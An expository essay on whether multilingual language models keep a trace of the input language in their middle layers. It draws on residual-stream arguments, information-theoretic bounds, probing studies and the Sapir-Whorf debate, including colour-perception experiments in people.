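# Does the language of the input persist in the middle layers of language models?

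## The question, and why some trace of the input language must remain

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages to predict how a text continues. It normally answers in the language of the question, and the same question in Hindi and in French usually gets much the same answer. One set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) handles all the languages, so what happens to the language of the question inside the model? A popular answer is that the early part of the model turns the words into something close to pure meaning, the middle part works on that meaning, and the last part turns the result back into words of the right language.

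Researchers disagree about how much of the input language persists in the middle layers. A 2026 blog post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, compared sentences in eight languages inside four recent models and concluded that the model "dissolves the concept of 'language' in its middle layers" and rebuilds it for the output. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026), whose full title ends with the answer "Everywhere", reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a small model. The blog post also draws a conclusion about linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people use influences (or, in the strong form, determines) how they think, so "persists" needs a careful definition.

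Some of the disagreement is about facts, and a fair amount is about what the terms mean. The transformer's architecture is enough to answer one version of the question without an experiment.

### From tokens to hidden states

The models in this dispute are all transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta). It then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. This initial vector doesn't depend on the surrounding tokens. A stack of layers then revises the vectors, with 32 layers in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

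Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give a formula for one step of the revision. In simpler notation it is

$$\text{new}_i = \text{old}_i + f_j(\text{old}_1,\ \text{old}_2,\ \dots,\ \text{old}_i)$$

The left side is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, and "old" marks hidden states from just before that layer. The function $f_j$ is the computation that layer $j$ performs on the hidden states of token $i$ and every token before it. Two kinds of component do most of this computation. Attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state into another's, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.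 It picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The plus sign in the formula matters a lot for what follows. A layer does not replace the hidden state, it adds to it. So at any depth the hidden state equals the original vector from the lookup plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever layer 3 added is still in the sum at layer 30 unless some layer in between has added its negative. (They saw hints that some components do exactly this kind of cleaning up, so deletion is possible.)

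A Hindi word enters the model as Hindi tokens, so the residual stream contains information about the input language from the start. That information stays there unless later layers actively remove it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives some direct evidence that it reaches the later layers. The study split the computation of GPT-2 and LLaMA models into small units called features, and found that a linear readout of early-layer features and token vectors predicts the language-specific features near the end of the model.

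"Middle layers" means roughly the second and third quarters of the stack. These are layers 5 to 12 in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, which Martins and Dunn studied; layers 21 to 60 in the 80-layer Llama-2; and layers 17 to 48 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B from the blog post. Nothing in the architecture marks these borders, and studies draw them differently. The blog post, for example, puts the language-neutral stretch of Qwen3.5-27B at about layers 10 to 45. Because models vary in depth, the same rule gives GPT-OSS-120B 18 middle layers and GLM-4.7 46.

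### Four languages in one prompt

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a prompt that lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, and then the French word "fleur" with an open quotation mark where the Chinese should go. The model correctly continues with 花. But applying the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer (a method known as the logit lens) gives the English "flower" as the top-ranked word. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, compared with 0.13% for Chinese.

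The input language is French because the word to translate is in French, although the examples in the prompt also contain Chinese. The answer is in Chinese. The latent language, meaning the language a given method attributes to a hidden state, is English, which is also the dominant language in training.

These are easily confused. In their abstract, Wendler and colleagues say the hidden states end up in a region specific to the "input language". That is accurate for prompts that ask the model to repeat or complete Chinese text. But when the model translates "fleur" into Chinese, the input word is French and the region is Chinese. With most ordinary prompts, the question and answer are in the same language, so an experiment on them cannot distinguish a trace of the question's language from a marker for the language of the coming answer.

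The latent language depends on the model at least as much as on the prompt. *LinguaMap* (2026) used prompts in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese and found a bias towards English through the early and middle layers of Qwen, but none in Bloom. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared three models of increasing multilingual ability and found that English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B. These results are evidence about a model's training data, but they don't settle whether the middle layers still encode that "fleur" is French.

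A hidden state that reads out as English may carry plenty of information about other languages. The logit lens detects only the part of the vector that points towards words in the vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues say explicitly that it misses the rest, which they think includes information about the target language. It would have to, since the model goes on to produce Chinese.

### Recoverable, dominant, used

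The word "persists" can make at least three different claims about the input language.

Persistence can mean that the language is *recoverable*, so that a classifier can identify it from the hidden states. Martins and Dunn took 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, and trained a simple classifier at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The классifier's macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer.

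Persistence can mean that the language is *dominant*, in that it separates hidden states more than meaning does. The blog post compares the two directly. In Qwen3.5-27B, sentences with the same content in different languages had an average similarity of 0.902 (on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way), and sentences in the same language with different content had 0.891. By that measure, meaning separated the states slightly more than language did, so language was not dominant. Martins and Dunn conclude that language does dominate at every layer of their smaller model, so they and the blog post do disagree on this point.

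Or it can mean that the model *uses* the information: change it, and what the model computes changes. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reviews several experiments of this type. Researchers found neurons that respond mainly to one language, altered their activity, and thereby steered which language the model wrote in, with the prompt left as it was. (Such neurons often sit in early and late layers, so the experiments demonstrate use somewhere in the model and not necessarily in the middle.)

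The input language can be recoverable from hidden states without being the main difference between them. Suppose that switching from French to Hindi moves every hidden state by 1 unit, in a direction that doesn't vary with meaning, and that sentences with different meanings in the same language lie 10 units apart. A classifier can use that direction to identify the language every time. But because each sentence is much closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences in its own language, a plot of these states would show clusters of meaning, and someone looking at it might conclude that language had vanished.

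Neither of these shows that the model uses language-specific information. The separate clusters at layer 8 show that the information is available there, but they can't show that the model uses it, though Martins and Dunn call them initial evidence that it does. To learn whether anything later in the model depends on the information, one has to change it and observe the effect.

### Why something must get through

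In a model with 64 layers, layers 31 to 64 compute everything from the hidden states that layer 30 outputs. They can use information about the original tokens or the output of layer 12 only if that information is still in the residual stream after layer 30.

Language models routinely answer a Hindi prompt in Hindi and its French translation in French, so the hidden states the two prompts produce at a middle layer must differ in a way that depends on the language. The remaining layers are a fixed function of those states. If the states were identical at every token position, the model would give the same probabilities for the next token and could not reliably begin one answer in Hindi and the other in French.

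That means "dissolves" and "rebuilds" can't be taken literally. If the middle layers removed the input language altogether, the late layers would have nothing to rebuild it from.

The condition "at every token position" is needed because an attention head in layer 50 can fetch information from an earlier token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can store information at one token and retrieve it this way many layers later. So the final token's hidden state might contain no trace of Hindi at layer 30, then pick it up at layer 50 from a word near the start of the question. The argument applies to the whole set of hidden states at a given depth, not to each one separately.

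Information theory turns this into a quantity. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

where $H(A)$, the entropy, measures the uncertainty about $A$ beforehand and $H(A \mid B)$ what remains of it afterwards. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing cannot create information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state it for the internal vectors of language models: for a property $T$, a representation $R$ and any function $c$, $I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R))$. Put the input language for $T$, the middle-layer states over all positions for $R$, and everything the late layers do for $c$, and the result is

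$$I(\text{language};\ \text{middle states}) \ \ge\ I(\text{language};\ \text{next token})$$

Models usually pick the next token partly at random, but the inequality still holds because the input language can affect that choice only through the hidden states.

Suppose that questions arrive in eight languages, all equally likely, and that the first token of the answer always reveals which one it was. Before we see that token, our uncertainty about the language is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and afterward it is zero. The token therefore carries 3 bits about the input language, so the hidden states at every layer, including the middle ones, must carry at least 3. They can't carry more, since there were only 3 bits of uncertainty to remove.

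In practice, different languages can share first tokens. Wendler and colleagues point out that the token "an" is common in English, French and German. If three of the eight languages always began their answers with the same token, and the other five each had their own, the remaining uncertainty would be $\frac{3}{8}\log_2 3 \approx 0.6$ bits, and the bound would drop to about 2.4 bits. If half of all answers in every language began with a digit that revealed nothing about the language, the bound would drop to 1.5 bits. From the second token on, the bound is less interesting because the answer's first word is now part of the input and may reveal the language by itself.

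If the user asks for every answer in English, the next token may reveal nothing about the input language, in which case the guarantee is 0 bits. Similarly, the "fleur" prompt requires the model to write Chinese whatever the language of the word it is translating, so the argument guarantees only a trace of Chinese in the middle layers. The French could be gone without violating the inequality.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) closes that gap with a stronger theorem. It proves that in a transformer with smooth components and randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts lead with probability one to different final hidden states, and that ordinary training preserves this property. Because the final state is a function of the full set of states at any earlier layer, those sets must differ too. A French prompt and its Hindi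 translation are different prompts, so in exact arithmetic the middle states contain everything the prompt reveals about its language, even when all eight answers are in English.

Their tests agree with the proof. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two shared a final-token hidden state at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the middle layer was 0.129 apart, well above the collision threshold of one millionth. The prompts came from Wikipedia, web text and code and were not sets of translations, so for translations we have to rely on the theorem. The team also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the text from the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. It made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through GPT-2 Small.

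But "recoverable", in this strict sense, then tells us almost nothing. Pimentel and colleagues anticipated this in 2020. If no two sentences share a representation, the representations hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentences themselves, and we can only study how *easily* that information can be extracted. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that accounts for ease of extraction by limiting the data available for learning to extract the property, and information measured this way can increase with processing. Late layers therefore cannot add information about the language in the strict sense, but they can make it much easier to extract, which is a milder version of the blog post's claim.

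This is also why the argument from the answer is still useful alongside the stronger theorem. A difference in the fifteenth decimal place would satisfy the theorem, but if the late layers reliably turn a difference into Hindi words for one prompt and French words for another, they must be able to use it.

### What the argument leaves open

Three bits take up very little of a hidden state. Each token in Llama 3.2 1B has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, and just one of them, taking eight distinguishable values, would be enough to record which of eight languages the prompt was in. The number of bits also doesn't determine how far apart the hidden states for different languages are. The inequality holds whether the 3 bits are encoded in a shift too small to see on a plot or in one large enough to swamp all differences of meaning.

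It also doesn't establish where the trace is, which might be on every token of the question or on only one. The first tokens of a sentence often fit several languages, and a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the earliest hidden states often cannot identify the language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that the features tied to a language tend to be inactive at the beginnings of sequences, where French, English and German are hard to tell apart. Even a whole sentence can be ambiguous. Martins and Dunn collected strings such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", which is equally good Spanish and Portuguese, and no hidden state computed from that string alone could reveal which of the two its writer meant. The choice of position also affects what a study can find. Martins and Dunn average over all the tokens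 of a sentence, while Wendler and colleagues look only at the last token, so a trace on one early word could show up in the first measurement but not the second.

The biggest gap is that a persisting language signal doesn't show whether the model reasons differently in different languages. One model could store the input language in a direction that the middle layers never use, compute the answer the same way for Hindi and French, and use that direction only in the late layers to choose the words. Another model's middle layers could follow different steps depending on the language and sometimes reach different conclusions. Both models can carry exactly 3 bits about the input language through every layer, and a classifier could identify the language perfectly in both. Telling them apart requires altering the language signal in the middle layers and checking whether the content of the answer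 changes along with its wording.

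## What persistence would show about language shaping reasoning

If a model's conclusions depend on its language signal, language is shaping its reasoning. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether this happens in people. Researchers debating the question in language models use the vocabulary of that argument, often without the precautions that psychologists learned to take.

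### The strong and weak forms

The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". After his death, other scholars turned this idea into the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, named after him and the linguist Edward Sapir. The strong form of the hypothesis is that speakers of some languages cannot think certain thoughts, while the weak form is that language only influences thought.

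Critics commonly dismiss the strong form as implausible and the weak form as banal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*. Language obviously has some influence on thought, if only because people learn so much from reading and conversation. A weak claim worth testing has to name a feature that one language requires and another leaves optional, and a psychological effect of using that feature habitually. For example, Spanish speakers must choose between an informal and a formal "you", and English speakers don't, so one could predict that Spanish speakers pay more attention to how formal a relationship is. If the feature were optional in both languages, any difference between the two groups might just as well come from their cultures.

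### Evidence from colour

Many of the tests use colour, because languages divide colours differently. In one common design, participants briefly see a colour and then have to pick it out of a pair. English speakers do better when they would call one of the pair green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in Berinmo, but not when only the English names differ, as *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* recounts.

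The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that experiments of this sort showed very little, because people may remember a colour both as an image and as a word, and they remember better with two fallible memories than with one.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* by using a task that needs almost no memory. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must call a shade either *goluboy* (lighter) or *siniy* (darker). Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched the top one. All three squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The team recruited 26 Russian and 24 English speakers, and 21 of each remained after exclusions.

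When the shades were close together, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if the two colours had different Russian names and 1,288 if they had the same name, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. English speakers had an advantage of 14 milliseconds at their own border between light and dark blue, which was not statistically significant. Neither group showed an advantage when the shades were further apart.

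The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed an eight-digit number during the task, but stayed at about 109 milliseconds when they instead held a pattern of black and white squares in memory. The effect therefore seems to need access to words at the moment of deciding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russian had permanently changed their eyesight.

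The effect may not be real. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task without the interference, with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. Neither the 17 Russian speakers nor the 18 controls were faster when the colours fell on opposite sides of the border between the two blues. In a second experiment, in Moscow, Russian speakers were faster across the border between light blue and green, but again not across the border between the blues. Martinovic et al. suspect that the 2007 result came from a combination of darker pairs, which take longer to tell apart, and a Russian group that was slow in general (1,085 milliseconds on average, against 734 in the retest).

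The retest differed from the original experiment. Its monitor could reproduce only 15 of the original 20 blues, and the Russian speakers in the first experiment had all begun a second language by the age of seven. One follow-up analysis did find faster responses at the border, for the whole sample as well as for the Russian speakers. Still, it's hard to put much weight on the 124 milliseconds now. Greek, which also has two basic words for blue, offers some independent support. *Language and Color Perception* describes an experiment in which the contrast between the two blues produced a larger brain response in Greek speakers than in English speakers.

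### Evidence from the brain

The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko has spent 15 years collecting evidence that language and thought are separate systems in the brain. Her group has scanned about 1,400 people and found a consistent set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that process language. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, she describes this network as an interface that stores the links between words and meanings, while thinking happens elsewhere. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of grammatical nonsense, as to sentences that make sense. Damage to it can leave people unable to speak or understand language but still capable of sophisticated thought.

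The clinical evidence is less clear than that. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients with brain damage took a card-sorting test of problem-solving. Of the patients, 70% completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients whose main difficulty was grammar reasoned well. Damage that destroys comprehension may also destroy other abilities, so these results don't prove that reasoning needs language. They do suggest that reasoning is more separable from grammar than from word meaning, which is awkward for Whorf in particular, who thought grammar mattered more than vocabulary.

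A separate language network wouldn't refute the weak form, because one system can influence another without being part of it. Winawer and colleagues explain their result in roughly this way, with information from language combining with information from the eyes while a person is making the decision.

### Two arguments about models

*Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (David Noel Ng, March 2026) argues that language models have much the same division of labour. If language shapes thought, Ng reasoned, two sentences in the same language should look more alike in the middle layers than two sentences with the same meaning. If language matters only for input and output, the sentences with the same meaning should look more alike. They did, by a small margin, so Ng concluded that the models contain an "anti-Whorfian bottleneck", in which the middle layers strip out language-specific biases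 that enter through the early layers.

Ng calls these the reasoning layers partly because of an earlier experiment. He had duplicated a block of middle layers in Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with no further training, and the enlarged model took first place on a public leaderboard. Duplicating early or late layers broke the model. This is decent evidence that the middle layers help solve problems, but it doesn't show whether they do so in the same way in every language.

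A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, drew the opposite lesson, replying that any trace of natural language in the middle layers would "in part validate Sapir-Whorf".

The two arguments share an assumption, which is that the amount of language left in the middle layers settles whether language shapes reasoning. To get from one to the other takes four separate claims:

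1. The input language is recoverable from the middle layers.
2. The model's computation uses it.
3. Using it changes the reasoning and not only the wording.
4. The change comes from the structure of the language and not from what people have written in it.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. The commenter infers the last claim directly from the first. Ng disputes the first claim, but he has shown only that language is not dominant, which leaves it recoverable and possibly in use.

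### Why a small trace could still matter

Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of a meaning vector 20 units long and a language vector 1 unit long, with the meaning, Hindi and French vectors all at right angles to one another. The similarity between a Hindi sentence and its French translation is then

$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 1^2} = \frac{400}{401} \approx 0.998$$

On a plot, the two sentences would nearly overlap. Suppose the model is answering a yes-or-no question, and a later layer computes a score from the hidden state. The model answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. The meaning contributes +0.2 to the score, and the language vector contributes −0.5 in Hindi and +0.5 in French. The totals are −0.3 and +0.7, so the model answers "no" in Hindi and "yes" in French.

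This only works because the question was a close call. If the meaning had contributed +5, the language would have made no difference. But we would expect a weak influence to show up in close calls. In the 2007 colour experiment, the advantage appeared only for shades that were hard to tell apart, and even there it was about a tenth of the response time. Comparing a sentence about photosynthesis with one about soup is an easy case, more like telling blue from orange, so it probably wouldn't reveal a weak influence.

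Ng's inference could also fail without a persisting language label. The early layers might give a Hindi word a slightly different meaning from its French counterpart. The middle layers could then produce different conclusions using exactly the same steps, because language had influenced the reasoning before they began. Ng accepts something close to this. He thinks the weak form "probably still holds" because languages differ in how they split into tokens and how much grammar they pack into a word, and he expects those differences to affect later processing.

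He also concedes that grouping by meaning doesn't directly show that a model reasons identically in all languages, that his 64 sentences were a proof of concept, and that "photosynthesis" is easier to translate than *Schadenfreude*. He did not test whether obligatory grammar matters, such as grammatical gender or evidentiality (marking how the speaker knows what they are reporting, as Quechua does), and he does not claim that his results hold for human minds. Given these limits, the evidence supports a much narrower conclusion than the post's closing statement that Sapir and Whorf "had it backwards".

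The result is evidence against the extreme view that a model's reasoning in Chinese has little in common with its reasoning in French. But it can't rule out the strong form of the claim that language shapes a model's reasoning. Every test sentence had a good translation in all eight languages, so the experiment could not detect a thought that the model can have in only one of them.

### Why a trace could be only a label

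By the data-processing argument, any model that reliably answers in the language of the question carries a trace of that language through its middle layers. By the commenter's standard, every such model would partly validate Sapir-Whorf without any experiment, even though the trace may be only a label that means "reply in Hindi" and has no effect on the content of the reply.

Psychologists make a similar distinction about people. Dan Slobin proposed that the obligatory features of a language affect thinking while a person is preparing to speak or write in it, and that the effect fades soon afterwards. Someone writing a letter in Spanish has to decide how formally to address the reader, and may stop thinking about it once the letter is finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this "thinking for speaking" as a rival to the usual Whorfian hypotheses, though it allows that one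 could stretch them to include it.

A language model's middle layers help predict its next token. If they contain information about Hindi while the model is generating a Hindi answer, that information could simply help word the answer, much as a speaker chooses the right form of "you". Testing whether the input language also shapes reasoning would require a task whose answer needs no Hindi.

On a more generous reading, the commenter's "residue of natural language" might mean that the middle layers work in something like English words, whatever the language of the prompt. The same English habits would then shape the answers to both Hindi and French questions. That might be a real influence of language on reasoning, but it would come from the dominant language of the training text, so it would give no reason to expect different reasoning from different input languages.

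### What would count as evidence

Recoverability is the easiest claim to test because it takes only a classifier, preferably tested on sentences about new subjects so that it can't use the topic as a clue. With eight equally common languages, accuracy well above the 12.5% expected from guessing supports the claim. If the classifier does no better than guessing, that would count against any easily readable trace of the language, at least at the token positions tested. It could never show that the trace was gone altogether, because of the invertibility theorem.

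To find out whether a model uses the language signal in its middle layers, an experimenter can remove the signal or swap it for another language's. The experimenter should compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will alter what a model does. If the swap has a clear effect and the random change does not, something later in the model depends on the signal. If neither has an effect, the model may not use the signal, or the later layers may have recovered the language from tokens that the experimenter did not change.

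A test of whether language shapes reasoning needs answers that look the same in every language, such as single letters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions this way in both Hindi and French, and picks different letters on 60 of them. The experimenter then reruns the Hindi prompts with the French signal in the middle layers. If 45 of the 60 answers switch to the letter that the French prompt got, and nearly all of the other 940 stay the same, the signal is affecting the choice of answer. If the 60 don't change, the disagreement probably has another cause, such as how the early layers process the Hindi words. If many answers change with no clear pattern, the edit may have damaged the model. If the model writes out its answers instead, a swap that changes them from Hindi to French but keeps the content would support the view that the signal is a label.

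Even a clean result there wouldn't establish linguistic relativity, because a model learns a language together with what its speakers write about. A model's answers can therefore differ between languages for reasons unrelated to grammar. It might describe a normal breakfast differently in Hindi and in French because Hindi and French texts describe different breakfasts. It may also reason worse in Hindi merely because it was trained on less Hindi text.

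*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) uses word vectors from two multilingual models to compare the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Less closely related languages differed more in every domain of meaning. This might reflect their structure, but related languages often share a history too, so the two influences are hard to separate. For social and cultural concepts, the differences also grew with geographic distance, as one would expect if neighbours influence each other.

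Matching the content of the test sentences across languages helps less than one might hope. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short chains of cause and effect in matching English and Chinese, each in forward and reverse order. They link their results to linguistic relativity, arguing that models absorb the usual Chinese order and apply it even where it leads to errors. But Chinese also allows the reverse order, though it is rare in Chinese text, so the preference reflects common usage rather than a requirement of the language. They themselves attribute the differences in the models' attention to the statistics of the training text, which they think stem from each language's conventions for expressing causes.

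A better test would separate grammar from culture. Turkish and Quechua, spoken on different continents, both require speakers to mark how they know certain things. Greek, which has long been in contact with Turkish, and Spanish, which has long been in contact with Quechua, have no such requirement. Suppose a model answered multiple-choice questions with only a letter. If its answers depended more on the source of a report in both Turkish and Quechua than in Greek and Spanish, grammar would be a plausible cause. If its answers in Turkish resembled those in Greek, and its answers in Quechua resembled those in Spanish, grammar would look irrelevant, at least for that feature.

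The cleanest approach is to control what the model learns, which nobody can do with people. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* does this on a small scale, comparing "Russian" and "English" versions of a network that imitates the wiring between brain areas. The Russian version's internal responses to different shades of blue were further apart, with a dissimilarity score of 11.93 against 7.92 for the English version. For shades of green, which the two languages divide up in the same way, the scores were 7.08 and 7.05. The equivalent for a language model would be to train two copies on the same English text, but add an evidential marker to every statement in one of them, without giving any information that the surrounding text doesn't already contain. If the two copies then reasoned differently about questions with no markers in them, and did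 so again after retraining from new random weights, the grammar would be the only systematic difference that could explain it.

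## Classifiers trained to read the language from hidden states

Several studies have found that a simple classifier can identify the input language from the hidden states at every layer. A study of models at different stages of training found that identifying the language from the middle layers gets harder as training goes on. Much of the disagreement between these findings seems to come from differences between the classifiers.

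### How a linear probe works

The usual classifier is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher runs sentences in several languages through the model and records the hidden states after one layer. Each sentence produces one hidden state per token, and the probe needs a single vector, so the researcher either averages the hidden states (mean pooling) or keeps just one of them, often the last. The probe then gives each language $k$ a probability based on that vector, $h$:

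$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

$w_k$ is a list of weights for language $k$, one for each number in the hidden state, and $w_k \cdot h$ is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights. The constant $b_k$ makes language $k$ more or less likely regardless of the hidden state. The probe is a logistic regression, so the researcher trains it by finding the weights and constants that make the correct languages as probable as possible, while keeping the language model fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences and repeats the procedure at the other layers.

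A linear probe can detect French if French sentences lie further along some direction than other sentences do. It can't learn a rule like "French if exactly one of two numbers in the hidden state is large", but a small neural network (an MLP probe) can. Comparing the two kinds of probe therefore shows whether the language information has a simple form.

With mean pooling, the score of the averaged vector equals the average of the scores that the individual tokens would get:

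$$w_k \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_k \cdot h_t$$

The classifier combines evidence from all $T$ tokens in a sentence. Names, numbers and commas may contribute nothing, but a few tokens like *dans* and *avec* can still shift its prediction towards French.

### High scores at every layer

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, probed six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI). They used English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences, with 5,000 per language for training and 2,500 for testing. The classifiers read the hidden state of each sentence's final token. At layer 0, the initial embedding lookup, accuracy was around 20%, the same as guessing. After one layer it was 93% to 100%, depending on the model. Kim and Lee report an average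 increase of about 76 percentage points and suggest that the architecture itself separates languages.

The jump may show only how quickly information about a sentence reaches its last token. In two of the models, the layer-0 accuracy for every language is exactly 0%, 20% or 40%. Averaging five training runs would give figures like these if the probe gave every sentence the same answer within each run, as it would have to if its input never varied. The final token was therefore probably identical in every sentence, perhaps because it was an end marker or padding. Layer 1 is the first layer where an attention head can copy information to that token from the words before it.

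Kim and Lee also report accuracy above 90% in every layer after layer 0 for all six models, but in their table GPT-OSS-20B reached only 88.4% in its last layer, where the probe recognised 59.2% of the Chinese sentences. That model averaged 85.5% over its layers. The other five averaged between 92.9% and 96.2%, and those averages seem to include the useless layer 0, so they are slightly too low.

An MLP probe gained less than one point on average, which suggests that the language information is mostly linear. GPT-OSS-20B is again the exception, with a gain of 4.5 points overall and 8.5 for Chinese. A later version of the study, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), limits the claim to five of the six models.

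Kim and Lee also checked whether the directions their probes learned point towards words of the right language. They assigned every token in the vocabulary to the language whose direction was closest. In models trained on a good deal of Chinese, 16.4% of the tokens assigned to Chinese were Chinese, compared with 3.9% in models trained mostly on English. For Spanish, French and German, the figure never exceeded 2%, and Kim and Lee conclude that models do not separate languages by surface features. But it's hard to conclude much from the low figures, because they recognised tokens of these three languages by their accents and special characters, so *casa* and *Haus* presumably weren't counted as Spanish and German.

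Martins and Dunn's fourth experiment used averaged hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B to tell about 200 languages apart, a much harder task than telling five apart. The sentences came from OpenLID, a collection of mostly news, Wikipedia and religious text for training language identifiers, and 20% of them were held back for testing. Macro F1 was highest in layer 1, at 0.91, and fell only to 0.88 or 0.89 in the middle layers and 0.88 in the last. (For Hindi, for example, F1 combines the share of sentences labeled Hindi that are in Hindi with the share of Hindi sentences that the probe finds. The macro average counts all languages equally.) Guessing would score about 0.005.

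For some languages, classifiers scored higher on the middle layers than on the first. The score for Spanish rose from 0.93 in layer 1 to 0.97 by layer 6, and the score for Portuguese rose from 0.93 to 0.96 by layer 9.

*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The experiment used FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in 204 languages. A linear probe on mean-pooled hidden states had an F1 score of 94.2 out of 100 in the first layer, 91.8 in the middle layer and 92.5 in the last.

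They then tried a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same model. For each test sentence, it finds the 256 nearest of 40,800 reference sentences and picks the most common language among them. It scored 83.7 in the first layer, 55.3 in the middle and 71.7 in the last. The drop from the first layer to the middle was 28 points, compared with 2.5 for the linear probe. On NusaX, a set of sentences in Indonesian regional languages and a few others, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 65.8 to 25.1, while the linear probe's fell from 95.6 to 87.1.

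Lopo and colleagues warn that linear probes may hide a loss of language information in the middle layers. Nearest neighbours depend on every difference between two hidden states, so differences in meaning can obscure differences in language. A linear probe can learn to ignore the directions in which meaning varies. The low nearest-neighbour score in the middle layers is good evidence that language makes up a smaller share of the differences there, but a linear probe can still extract the language information easily.

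LaBSE, an older model trained to give translations similar vectors, is an extreme case. In its last layer, the nearest-neighbour method scored 3.9 on FLORES-200, while a linear probe scored 70.9.

### Why the BLOOM results look different

BLOOM is a family of open multilingual models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) used these checkpoints to study how the language signal develops. For each language, the researchers picked one random token from each of 100 sentences. They trained a logistic regression on 80 of the resulting hidden states and tested it on the other 20.

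After 1,000 training steps, the probe did well at every layer of the 24-layer BLOOM-560M. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was 57% in layer 1, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then rose again until it matched that of the earlier checkpoint. Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this as compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by representing a concept once instead of once per language.

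The fall in accuracy probably reflects a real change in the model. The researchers also looked, for each of 200 concepts such as "earthquake", for the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted that a sentence contained the concept. Late in training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, and the overlap was largest in layers 10 to 17.

At layer 14, the probe was less able to identify the language from one token after training on 80 examples. The states at that layer must still have contained the language information, at the same token or an earlier one, because the probe can identify the language near the end of the model.

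Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a different curve in the same family of models. This study used the finished BLOOM-1.7B, 1,000 parallel sentences per language, and a small non-linear probe trained on individual tokens. It measured the share of the uncertainty about the language that the hidden state removes,

$$1 - \frac{H(\text{language} \mid \text{hidden state})}{H(\text{language})}$$

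where 0 means that the probe learns nothing from the hidden state and 1 means that it is always certain and correct. This share rose with depth, with no fall in the middle, both in BLOOM and in mGPT, another multilingual model.

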